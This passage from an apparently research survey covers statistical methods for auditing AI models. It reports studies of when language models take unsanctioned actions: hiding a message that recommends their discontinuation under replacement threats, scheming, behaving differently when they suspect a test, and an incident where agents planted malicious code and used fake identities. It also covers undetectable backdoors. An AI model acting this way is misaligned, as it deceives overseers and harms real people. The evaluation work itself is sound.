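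The averages ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest average is equivalent to every interaction becoming about 4.5 times larger or smaller. When the template changed the model's answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign and fewer than 7% stayed similar. When the answer stayed the same, most important interactions still reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

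Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, in larger models, and in models that use all their parameters for every token. Adding a solved example to the prompt also lowered sensitivity. In all four comparisons, mostly the interactions among a few words improved, and interactions among many words remained the least stable. The same patterns appeared with open-ended questions and paraphrased instructions.

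The effects of large groups may be unstable partly because of how they are calculated. The effect of a group of k words is found by adding and subtracting 2ᵏ outputs. If each output changed by an independent random amount, the variance of the change in the effect would be 4 times that of a single output for a pair of words and 256 times for eight words. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier expansion partly because it does not amplify noise in this way. Comparing Fourier coefficients across templates would show how much of the instability remains.

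In a simpler analysis, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) combined 12 templates with 500 examples from each of several datasets and ran the resulting prompts on models of up to about 4 billion parameters. The choice of template usually affected the models' logits more than the choice of question. An auditor who reports an interaction should therefore repeat the analysis with several templates, or make the template one of the random inputs.

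### Sobol indices for components of a transformer

An auditor with access to a model's weights can apply the same methods to parts of the model instead of parts of the prompt. Butler and colleagues turned off 5,000 random subsets of 96 attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, in Llama 3.1 8B and recorded how many of 120 history questions the model answered correctly with each subset off. Removing heads chosen with the resulting surrogate reduced accuracy on other questions less than removing heads chosen with a linear one. Interactions between heads in the same layer were more important in the later layers.

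This surrogate describes only what happens when heads are turned off. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) shows that replacing a component's output can lead to quite different conclusions. Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers each have an attention block and a feed-forward block, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each block's output at the last token of a prompt with its output for another prompt, and measured the change in the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. From these changes they estimated the block's total Sobol index with the Monte Carlo formula described earlier, which needs no surrogate. They then repeated the calculation with the block's output set to zero.

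In one test, GPT-2 small correctly completed the sentence "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the first feed-forward block's output with its output from a sentence about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th place among the model's predictions. Over 500 pairs of factual prompts, this block had the highest index of all 24 blocks under replacement, about 0.18. Setting its output to zero did less harm than replacing it, with an index of only about 0.08, and three standard measures of importance ranked the block between 9th and 13th.

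Guo and colleagues also looked at what kind of information the block carries. Its index was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both the subject and the relation, such as being a citizen of a country. The index fell to 0.081 when the prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject, so the block mainly carries information about the relation. An attention block in the tenth layer responded mostly to the subject. These roles depended on the task. When the model had to identify who received an object in a sentence, that attention block was among the most sensitive to replacement.

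The outputs of different blocks are strongly dependent, since each layer uses the results of the earlier ones. Replacing one output can therefore create a combination that never occurs in normal use. To limit this, Guo and colleagues took each replacement from one of the ten most similar prompts, as judged by the model's output and the contributions of its layers. They also bound the difference between their index and an ideal Sobol index for independent components:

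error ≤ (16Bε₁ + 3ε₂)/v,

where B is the largest possible size of the output, v a lower limit on its variance, ε₁ the error from imperfect replacement and ε₂ the error from dependence. Choosing similar prompts reduces only ε₁. A true total index cannot exceed 1, so they discard any block whose estimate does. This catches only extreme cases, because dependence can also distort an index that stays below 1.

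In a separate check, the outputs of 22 of GPT-2 small's 24 blocks were set to zero. The model still answered 70.0% of the factual prompts correctly when the two remaining blocks were those with the highest replacement indices, compared with 57.4% when the two were chosen by the effect of zeroing them. The experiments covered only small models and single-token answers.

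## Which circumstances make language models take unsanctioned actions

SPEX and related methods explain one answer to one prompt. An auditor may also want to know which circumstances make a language model act against the wishes of the people it works for. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) treats these circumstances as experimental inputs. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It independently varied 12 features of the situation over 628,653 runs, covering 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces.

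### Twelve factors in eleven workplaces

Each of the 11 workplace environments gives the model a routine job and an opportunity for unsanctioned action, meaning an action that violates norms or human intentions. In one, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can hide a message that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it drafts emails and can fail to send one that opposes a purchase of graphics processors. The environments are variations on six basic scenarios. GPT-5 read each transcript and judged whether the unsanctioned action had occurred.

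| Factor | Settings | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | 2 | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal |
| Goal conflict | 2 | Whether the company's aims conflict with the model's |
| Threat | 3 | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none |
| Oversight | 2 | Whether people will review the model's actions |
| Efficacy | 2 | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its effect |
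| Reasoning privacy | 8 | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning |
| Instruction against misalignment | 5 | Whether the prompt forbids actions people would not want |
| Independence instruction | 5 | Whether the model should act alone or consult people |
| Reasoning instruction | 6 | How the model should think about its task |
| Filler | 2 | How much irrelevant material the model receives |
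| Date | 8 | When the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning tag | 8 | The label the model puts around its reasoning |

The researchers call the first six factors strategic. They wanted to test instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as their own survival. If this is true of language models, they should take unsanctioned actions more often when doing so would serve their goals and people are unlikely to notice.

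The researchers drew the settings independently, so every run provides evidence about all the factors at once. They weighted the draws to see more unsanctioned actions, including a goal in 89% of runs and a goal conflict in 75%. Some environments lack some factors, such as the spam filter, which has no goal conflict or threat.

### Outputs that differ from run to run

A language model picks each word at random from the probabilities it computes, so two runs with the same settings can end differently. Simulators of epidemics or stock prices have the same problem because they contain random events the analyst does not control. An ordinary polynomial chaos expansion gives one number for each input, so it cannot reproduce the spread of outcomes across repeated runs. An analyst can still fit it to a summary of that spread, such as the probability of failure.

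The usual R² is then misleading. Suppose a model takes an unsanctioned action in 10% of runs for half of the settings and in 30% for the other half. If we code the outcome as 0 or 1, its variance is 0.16, and only 0.01 of that comes from the settings. A surrogate that predicts each probability exactly would have an R² of only 0.06 on single runs. If the auditor repeats each setting 30 times and compares the surrogate with the averages, its R² rises to 0.67.

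Zhu and Sudret (2022), in *Stochastic polynomial chaos expansions to emulate stochastic simulators*, built a surrogate for the whole distribution of outputs. They added an artificial random input Z and some Gaussian noise ε:

output at x ≈ c₀ψ₀(x, Z) + c₁ψ₁(x, Z) + … + ε.

For a fixed x, the right-hand side is still random, and the coefficients determine the shape of its distribution. For example, μ(x) + σ(x)Z with a standard normal Z gives a Gaussian output whose mean and spread both depend on x. Higher powers of Z can produce distributions with two peaks.

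Least squares won't work because Z can't be observed, so Zhu and Sudret choose the coefficients that make the observed outputs most likely. The noise term is necessary because without it the formula could assign an infinite probability density to a single observed output. The method needs only one run at each input, while estimating the distribution separately at each input takes many. *Reliability analysis for non-deterministic limit-states using stochastic emulators* (2024) applies the method to failure analysis.

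Such a surrogate would suit an audit of a quantity, like how much money an agent spends. A yes-or-no outcome is simpler because the probability of a yes determines its whole distribution. For simple families of distributions like this one, Zhu and Sudret point to generalised linear models, which the AISI researchers used.

### A logistic surrogate

The study's formula is

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))),

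where Fᵢ is the setting of factor i and cᵢ assigns a number to each setting. The sum b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂) is the logit of the probability, the same transformation that Bahr and colleagues applied to the weld classifier's output. When the researchers combined several models or environments, they gave each pair of model and environment its own b but used the same cᵢ for all of them.

Järviniemi and colleagues call their model a Bayesian generalised linear model, but it has the same structure as a polynomial chaos expansion of the logit with only single-input terms. A factor with m settings needs m − 1 functions besides the constant, and an analyst can make these orthonormal under the sampling distribution. The squared coefficients would then give Sobol indices for the logit, which the study does not report.

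The method is Bayesian because it starts with a prior distribution for each coefficient cᵢ and updates it with the data. Each prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which pulls poorly measured effects towards zero, much as the penalty in ridge regression does.

The study reports effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If a model takes an unsanctioned action in 10% of runs, the odds are 1 to 9. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%. A second such factor raises them to 4 to 9, or 31%. But if the rate had started at 90%, the first factor would have raised it only to 95%. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates only when the action is rare.

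Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% (an odds ratio of 5.2) is a much bigger change than one from 50% to 54% (an odds ratio of 1.2).

In the example, the second factor adds 13 percentage points after the first, but would add only 8 on its own. Each factor's effect on the probability therefore depends on the other, but only in the fixed way the formula sets. The formula cannot represent a factor that has an effect only when another is present.

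### What the formula leaves out

The 12 factors allow 7,372,800 combinations of settings. The formula describes them with an intercept and 41 coefficients. Including every interaction between two factors would add 734 coefficients.

If a model behaves strategically, the effect of one circumstance should depend on others. Whether an action would work should matter more when the model has a goal that the action serves, and less when people will review the action anyway. A formula without interaction terms averages over these cases.

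In an appendix, Järviniemi and colleagues report an exploratory test of whether efficacy mattered more when the model had a goal, when there was no oversight, or under particular reasoning instructions. They found no significant interactions. They did not look further, partly because they expected interactions to be small and to average out across models and environments. The sampling also made the test involving goals harder, because only about 1.65% of runs, or roughly 9,500 runs in the ten environments that varied both factors, combined an ineffective action with no goal.

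The researchers have published their transcripts, and the data would support a broader search. A full pairwise formula has 776 coefficients, and pooling all the runs gives about 810 runs for each. A single model in a single environment has only about 2,500 runs on average, or about three per coefficient. An auditor would need sparse regression to fit the formula to those runs alone, especially because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information than a number.

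Another appendix reports a test of how well the formula fits. For a few pairs of model and environment, the researchers randomly chose some of the combinations of settings they had already run and ran each 29 more times. With 30 runs per combination, they could estimate how accurate a perfect surrogate would be and compare their formula with it. They measured accuracy by entropy instead of variance.

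On average, an extended formula captured about half of what was predictable. It included details specific to each environment and separate coefficients for the eight goals a model might receive. The 12-factor formula often captured much less. These figures are rough, since one estimate exceeded 100%. The rest could come from interactions or from details that neither formula includes. In one environment, the researchers attribute the gap to a random choice of which documents the model had to review.

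The published effects are therefore averages over many situations. They are not reliable predictions for any particular one.

### What raised the rate

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that goal instructions and goal conflicts had the largest effects of the strategic factors, changing the rate of unsanctioned action by a factor of roughly 1.5. The researchers also fitted the formula separately to each of the 253 pairs of model and environment. When these two factors had a significant effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. The effects of threats and claims about private reasoning were less consistent, and those of oversight and efficacy were less consistent still.

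Explicit instructions mattered about as much as goals did. Models took fewer unsanctioned actions when instructed in the prompt to avoid actions people would not want or to consult people when uncertain.

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers fitted the formula with only the strategic factors, only the others, both groups, and neither. Let A, B and C be the improvements in log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from the first three versions over the last. The strategic share is

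(A − B + C) / (2C).

For example, if A = 60, B = 50 and C = 100, the strategic factors improve the fit by 60 when added first and by 50 when added second. Their share is the average, 55%. This is again the Shapley value, applied to two groups of factors instead of the parts of a prompt.

For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%, and overall it was slightly above half. AISI acknowledges that a different choice of factors could have given a different split. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the strategic factors have 13 coefficients and the others have 28. AISI did not correct for this, but expects that doing so would raise the strategic share only a little.

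Whether an unsanctioned action would work had little effect on how often the models took it. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent features of the story than to the consequences of their actions. But the models may have missed the cues about whether the action would work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that these cues were often subtle, such as a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later anyway, while goal conflicts filled several paragraphs.

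The strategic factors did not become clearly more or less important as models became more capable. Sensitivity to goal conflict seemed to increase, with especially large effects for the three Claude 4.5 models. Much of this came from the email about graphics processors. When there was a goal conflict, these models often asked the user to confirm before sending it, which the judge counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent.

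When the researchers excluded the four environments where innocent explanations were most plausible, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, and the strategic share also fell. The apparent trend may therefore reflect greater caution rather than more strategic behaviour.

### Circular analysis

In the first versions of the environments, the models typically took no unsanctioned actions. The researchers had to revise the environments until some appeared, which created a risk of circular analysis. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis, or "double dipping", as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it.

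Suppose researchers try ten wordings of a scenario in which the model faces replacement. For each wording, the rate of unsanctioned action is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Without the threat, each wording's rate is drawn independently from the same range, so threats have no general effect. The highest rate under threat will be about 18%, and removing the threat from that wording will reduce its rate to 10% on average. The difference is real for that wording, so new runs would confirm it, but it doesn't show that threats raise the rate in general.

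To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on randomly drawn settings and models and aimed to raise the average rate. In the example, this would favour wordings with high rates both with and without the threat, so the comparison would stay fair. They also registered their research questions before the study.

This protection is incomplete because the researchers did not draw the settings evenly. The model had a goal in 89% of runs, so a revision that worked only with a goal would still look successful, which could exaggerate the effect of goals. The researchers acknowledge the problem but consider it minor. Their efficacy results partly support this view. The unsanctioned action would have worked in 85% of runs, which is nearly as uneven, yet efficacy had only a small effect.

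Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, found a much larger effect of goals, but their study is more prone to circular analysis. They generated scenarios that gave the model a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, then kept the 400 in which at least one of four models schemed, meaning that it covertly pursued a misaligned goal. Without a goal, hint or pressure, the five models they tested schemed in 22% to 32% of these scenarios. Adding the goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in four of them. Part of this increase could come from selecting scenarios in which a model had already schemed when given a goal.

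Their automated judge flagged every case that humans had labelled as scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%. This combination is possible only if the judge labelled every transcript in the comparison as scheming. The comparison therefore does not show that the judge can recognise innocent behaviour, and some of the scheming it found in runs without a goal may be false alarms.

Unlike the AISI study, the one by Ruan and colleagues reports results for every combination of goal and pressure. Pressure, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, raised the rate by 2 to 8 percentage points when there was no goal and added little when there was one.

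### Models that suspect a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured effects may not apply to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning, where they had access to it, for suspicions of being tested. These suspicions were most common in the Claude 4.5 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion in 46% of the transcripts they checked. The rate was 11% in the environments where it sorted an executive's messages and 91% in one where it reviewed transcripts from copies of itself for cheating.

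The factors also affected whether models suspected a test. A goal conflict raised the odds of suspicion by up to a factor of two, perhaps because such conflicts are more common in tests than in real workplaces. Its measured effect on unsanctioned action may therefore be partly a response to the suspected test. The researchers considered estimating the effect of suspicion separately, but they had no strong evidence on it from their data.

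A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also change how the judge classifies a run. In one transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. The judge counted this as unsanctioned because the model had not reported a security alert.

A model may also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six open-weight models for this. They built linear probes from 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe could distinguish test questions from real conversations more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of suspicion,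 and the probe's scores barely correlated with what the models wrote. The probes may have partly responded to style, since benchmark questions read differently from ordinary chats.

The evidence on how a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated suspicion to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that stating a suspicion has little effect on behaviour. Heidari and colleagues mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

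A model may also behave worse when it treats its situation as a test. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

### Rates near zero and newer models

Even after the revisions, 74 of the 253 pairs of model and environment produced no unsanctioned actions. GPT-5 took none in 10 of the 11 environments. Such pairs provide almost no information about the factors, so the factors' estimated effects in those pairs stay close to the prior. The researchers revised the environments to produce the behaviour, favoured settings likely to increase it, and collected more runs where they expected to learn more, so the overall rate of 21% is not an estimate of how often models take unsanctioned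 actions in real use.

The study's most capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, now have successors, and the results may not apply to these newer models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some newer models behaved in July 2026 in a test that nobody had adjusted to produce unsanctioned actions. Agents attempted a security challenge 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' filters against misuse turned off. In 10 of the runs, they took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. AISI does not yet know how far the agents believed they were in a test.

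AISI thinks that contributing factors included the difficulty of the task, the open internet access, and a faulty prompt that in some runs made the task appear impossible without breaking its rules. None of these is among the 12 factors in the earlier study, but an evaluator could test all three by turning each on or off in a simulated network with no outside connection. Running each of the eight combinations 200 times would take 1,600 runs. If about 20% of those runs led to unsanctioned action, the estimate of every coefficient, including the three-way interaction, would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

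## A blinded audit of clinical models with planted flaws

Nobody knows how strongly a goal or a threat affects a language model, so AISI could not check its estimates against a right answer. Researchers who plant a flaw in a model can check whether an auditor finds it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models that predict how patients fare after a stroke. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, had only query access.

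### The models and their flaws

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Liu and Yang used 25 facts recorded at enrolment, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was unconscious, to predict death within six months and, separately, death or dependency at six months. For each outcome they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a set of gradient-boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate curves for single inputs and a few pairs. All eight models were about equally accurate.

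The researchers then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a function to its logit:

- **An under-predicted subgroup.** The logit falls by 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as being at least 80 and having a particular type of stroke. This turns a 20% risk of death into 8%. The subgroups contained 6% to 13% of patients.
- **A reversed risk factor.** If f(x) is the clean model's logit and f(r) is its logit with the factor set to a reference value, the flawed model returns f(r) − (f(x) − f(r)). A factor that used to raise the logit by 0.8 now lowers it by 0.8.
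- **An implausible step.** The logit jumps up or down by 1 when age, blood pressure or the time since the stroke passes a cut point.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. Its only tool was a calculator that ran code the auditor wrote and returned the audited model's logit for any inputs the auditor chose. The models had random identifiers, and the prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it did ask for problems under three headings that matched the three kinds of flaw.

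Before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed a gap in the blinding. The calculator's error messages exposed the layer of code that added the flaw. They fixed this, and a later search of the 1,219 calls in the query-only runs found no attempt to look inside the tool or the model.

The researchers wrote the judging rules before they trained any model, and a program applied them. For a subgroup to count as found, the patients shared by the reported and planted subgroups had to make up at least half of all patients in the two combined, and the reported shift had to be −0.5 or lower. For a reversal, GPT-6 Astra had to name the factor. For a step, it had to name the input and the direction, and locate the cut with an error of at most 10% of the input's range.

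### Surrogates written by a language model

The prompt also specified a surrogate made of linear terms, products of two inputs, and hinge terms of the form max(x − k, 0). A hinge is a ReLU unit with one input, so it reproduces a kink exactly. These terms are not orthonormal, so their squared coefficients do not give Sobol indices.

For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted an analyst's surrogate by least squares, with 42 terms that included two interactions and smooth curves for the continuous inputs. The table shows the average R² on later patients' inputs and the number of problems GPT-6 Astra reported per run.

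| Audited models | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², analyst | Problems reported per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 4.1 |
| All | 0.976 | 0.959 | 11.8 |

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates left an average of 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 4.1% for the analyst's. But GPT-6 Astra used a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products, which makes a formula too long for a clinician to understand at a glance. The extra terms may explain much of the advantage, since the analyst's formula could include only two interactions.

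Liu and Yang did not try a polynomial chaos expansion. With 25 inputs, a degree-2 expansion has 351 terms and would take few queries to fit. But the inputs are dependent. A patient's stroke has only one clinical type, for example, so the inputs for two types are never both "on". An analyst would need one of the methods for dependent inputs to get meaningful variance shares.

As with the ten-input trigger, a surrogate could miss a planted subgroup entirely and still have a high R². The required form of surrogate allowed products of only two inputs, so it could not exactly represent a subgroup defined by three conditions. GPT-6 Astra reported the flaws separately, in its list of problems.

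### Flaws found and false reports

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so we count them as 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. It missed only the smallest reversal. In the clean model, the reversed factor changed the logit by 0.29 on average, compared with at least 0.44 for the factors in the other reversals.

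A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this audit found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the script, because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of risk factors whose direction of effect is well established. GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge and design its own search. But its prompt also listed the three kinds of flaw, so the study does not show how well it would find a kind that the prompt did not list.

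GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its 1,132 reports against the audited models. For a step or a subgroup to pass, the model's average behaviour had to show a shift of at least 0.25 in the reported direction. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did. They then classified the failures:

| Reported problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Present but too small | True for some patients | Not found in the model |
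|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Only 15% of the checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model at all. Most of the other failures were small steps in the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines, whose outputs are built from steps. The median step was 0.15, which would raise a risk from 20% to 22.5%. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, and the "too small" category has no lower limit, so it includes steps that no clinician would care about.

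Reports that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction were the least reliable. At least 21 of the 22 such reports that passed described planted reversals. At most one of the 92 reports that didn't describe a planted reversal passed.

The clean models are the harder test for an auditor who does not know whether a model is flawed. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on them, so a list of problems alone is weak evidence that a model is flawed. The order of the list is more useful, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models. The figures imply that an auditor who checked only the first problem on each list, and flagged the model if the check confirmed that problem, would have flagged at least 94% of the runs on flawed models and 25% of those on clean ones. The 25% figure is imprecise because it comes from only eight models.

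Other studies also found that language models struggle to recognize when a system has no flaws. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had a language model read the weights of small networks for planning radiotherapy. The model identified planted flaws visible in single units, but it did not reliably clear correct networks or find learned triggers. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a language model reviewed the work of a chain of AI agents. When an agent had raised a false alarm in a faultless case, the auditor blamed an agent 62.6% of the time, compared with 40.4% in cases with a real defect.

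A surrogate can also describe a model accurately without being true of patients, because a flexible model learns some noise and an accurate description includes it. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that were not established medical knowledge, and only 11% of them held in patients enrolled later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. After Liu and Yang discarded the relationships that the training data did not support, 33% of the rest held, about the same as the 30% for candidates from an ordinary regression.

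### Why these flaws suited queries

The models had 25 inputs with meaningful names, and each flaw depended on at most three of them. There are 300 pairs and 2,300 triples of inputs, so an auditor can test them all. The trigger described earlier involved ten inputs, and there are about 3.3 million groups of that size.

GPT-6 Astra could find flaws that affected few patients because it built its own inputs. One reversal concerned unconsciousness and changed the predictions for only 1% of patients. All three runs found it, since an auditor can switch that input on in every query. An auditor of a language model has no such list of inputs, and a harmful condition might be a topic, a phrase or a combination of circumstances that nobody has thought to vary.

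Queries were also plentiful because each call could run for 60 seconds, and a small clinical model can return many predictions in that time.

Access to the weights added little. For the two clean neural networks, GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had an average R² of 0.951 when the calculator also held the weights and 0.947 when it did not. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study on simulated patients, gave similar results for networks with up to 38,401 weights. With a calculator, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, and did equally well with and without the weights. With the weights in its prompt but no calculator, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

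These results apply to flaws that are easy to reach with queries. Weights may be more useful for estimating very rare outputs, as in the cumulant calculations described earlier.

### Fairness from an expansion's coefficients

Some auditors look for one specific problem, such as unequal treatment of two groups of people. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) proposed measuring this with Sobol indices. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (Ruess, 2024) showed how to compute a related measure from a polynomial chaos expansion.

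The measure is an input's Shapley effect, which divides the variance due to each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For independent inputs, it is

sum of S(u)/|u| over all groups u that contain the input,

where S(u) is the Sobol index of the group. Suppose b in the earlier example 1 + 2a + b + 3ab is a sensitive trait, such as sex. With uniform inputs, its effect is 0.125 + 0.375/2 ≈ 0.31, and that of a is 0.5 + 0.375/2 ≈ 0.69. Unlike total Sobol indices, Shapley effects always add up to 1. Ruess also proves an error bound for these effects, similar to the earlier one for Sobol indices.

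Ruess extends the method to dependent inputs by first transforming them into independent ones, but the extension is wrong in general. Suppose a lending score equals the applicant's income, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with a sensitive trait. If both are Gaussian with variance 1, the trait's Shapley effect is 0.6²/2 = 0.18. The transformation processes the inputs one at a time, and the method gives 0.36 if the trait comes first and 0 if income does. The proof treats knowing a transformed input as equivalent to knowing the original, which is guaranteed only for the first input. This error is serious for fairness audits because sensitive traits are often correlated with other inputs. Ruess did not test the method on any model.

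Variance shares also don't show which group a model favours, because squaring a coefficient removes its sign. For independent on/off inputs, the coefficient itself is more informative. The average output when the sensitive input is on, minus the average when it is off, is exactly twice that input's coefficient. An auditor can estimate this coefficient without fitting the rest of the expansion. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) estimates robustness and several kinds of fairness from such coefficients without reconstructing the model. In the paper's tests, this was more accurate and took fewer queries than the methods it was compared with.

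### Two surrogates that bracket the answer

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses surrogates to find a range for a fairness gap in a language model. The AUC measures how well the model ranks examples, such as toxic and harmless comments. It is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The fairness gap is the difference in AUC between comments about two groups of people. The auditor already has the correct labels and queries the model only to get its scores.

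The method works in rounds:

1. Query the audited model on a small balanced set of examples.
2. Train two small language models as surrogates. Both must match all the scores seen so far within a tolerance, but one makes the fairness gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. Query the examples on which the two surrogates disagree most, and retrain them. Stop when their two gaps are close enough.

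The first test used a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. The method needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. The second test used GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's occupations from short biographies. The method needed 340 queries and balanced sampling needed 1,748. The advantage was smaller if an error of 0.05 was acceptable, with the method needing 148 queries and balanced sampling 212.

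These counts are optimistic for a real audit. Hartmann and colleagues knew the true gap and counted queries until the average error over 20 repetitions fell below the target. A real auditor cannot see the error and has to rely on the distance between the two surrogates. For the biased classifier, the range between the surrogates contained the true gap more than 95% of the time. This happened less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs much more from the surrogates, and the researchers warn that the range does not guarantee coverage in that case. The true gaps for GPT-4.1-mini were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself.

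### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Auditors often choose the next test after seeing the last result and stop when they have found enough. This makes ordinary significance tests invalid, because an auditor who keeps checking will eventually get a significant result by chance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets.

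Here, a failure mode is a group that makes up at least 5% of inputs and on which the model's accuracy is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 83%, and the auditor bets that accuracy in a suspicious group is only 63%. The auditor starts with one unit of money and draws a random case from the group. A correct answer from the model multiplies the auditor's money by 0.63/0.83 ≈ 0.76, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.37/0.17 ≈ 2.18. The auditor can switch to another group at any time.

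If the true accuracy is exactly 83%, the average multiplier is 0.83 × 0.76 + 0.17 × 2.18 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. If accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, if the model has no failure mode, the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20. An auditor who reaches 20 units can therefore report a failure mode with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however they chose the cases and decided when to stop. Reaching 20 units would typically take about 18 cases in a group where accuracy is really 58%.

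Zhou and colleagues tested several versions of the method, including one that adjusts the size of the bet as results come in. One test used a language model that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst of 28 categories. The automated auditor was not given the accuracy for each category, but it learned to concentrate on those where the model was weak.

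*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) also lets the auditor stop early, when the evidence shows that a fairness gap is above or below a legal tolerance. Its stopping limits have no exact guarantee on the error rate. Audits often ended without a conclusion when the model's gap was close to the tolerance.

The method of Zhou and colleagues can also end with a pass, after the auditor has used a minimum number of cases to search for a failure mode. A pass shows only that this auditor's search did not find one. In their simulations, models with a real failure mode often passed when the search strategy was weak. They prove that a pass implies a robust model only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the search strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists.

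Even then, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least 5% of inputs, which would include the subgroups that Liu and Yang planted but not a rare trigger. No search strategy can remove this limit completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant behaviour that no practical number of queries will reveal. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only mislabel training data cannot hide a trigger this well from a defender who has the weights and enough labelled examples.
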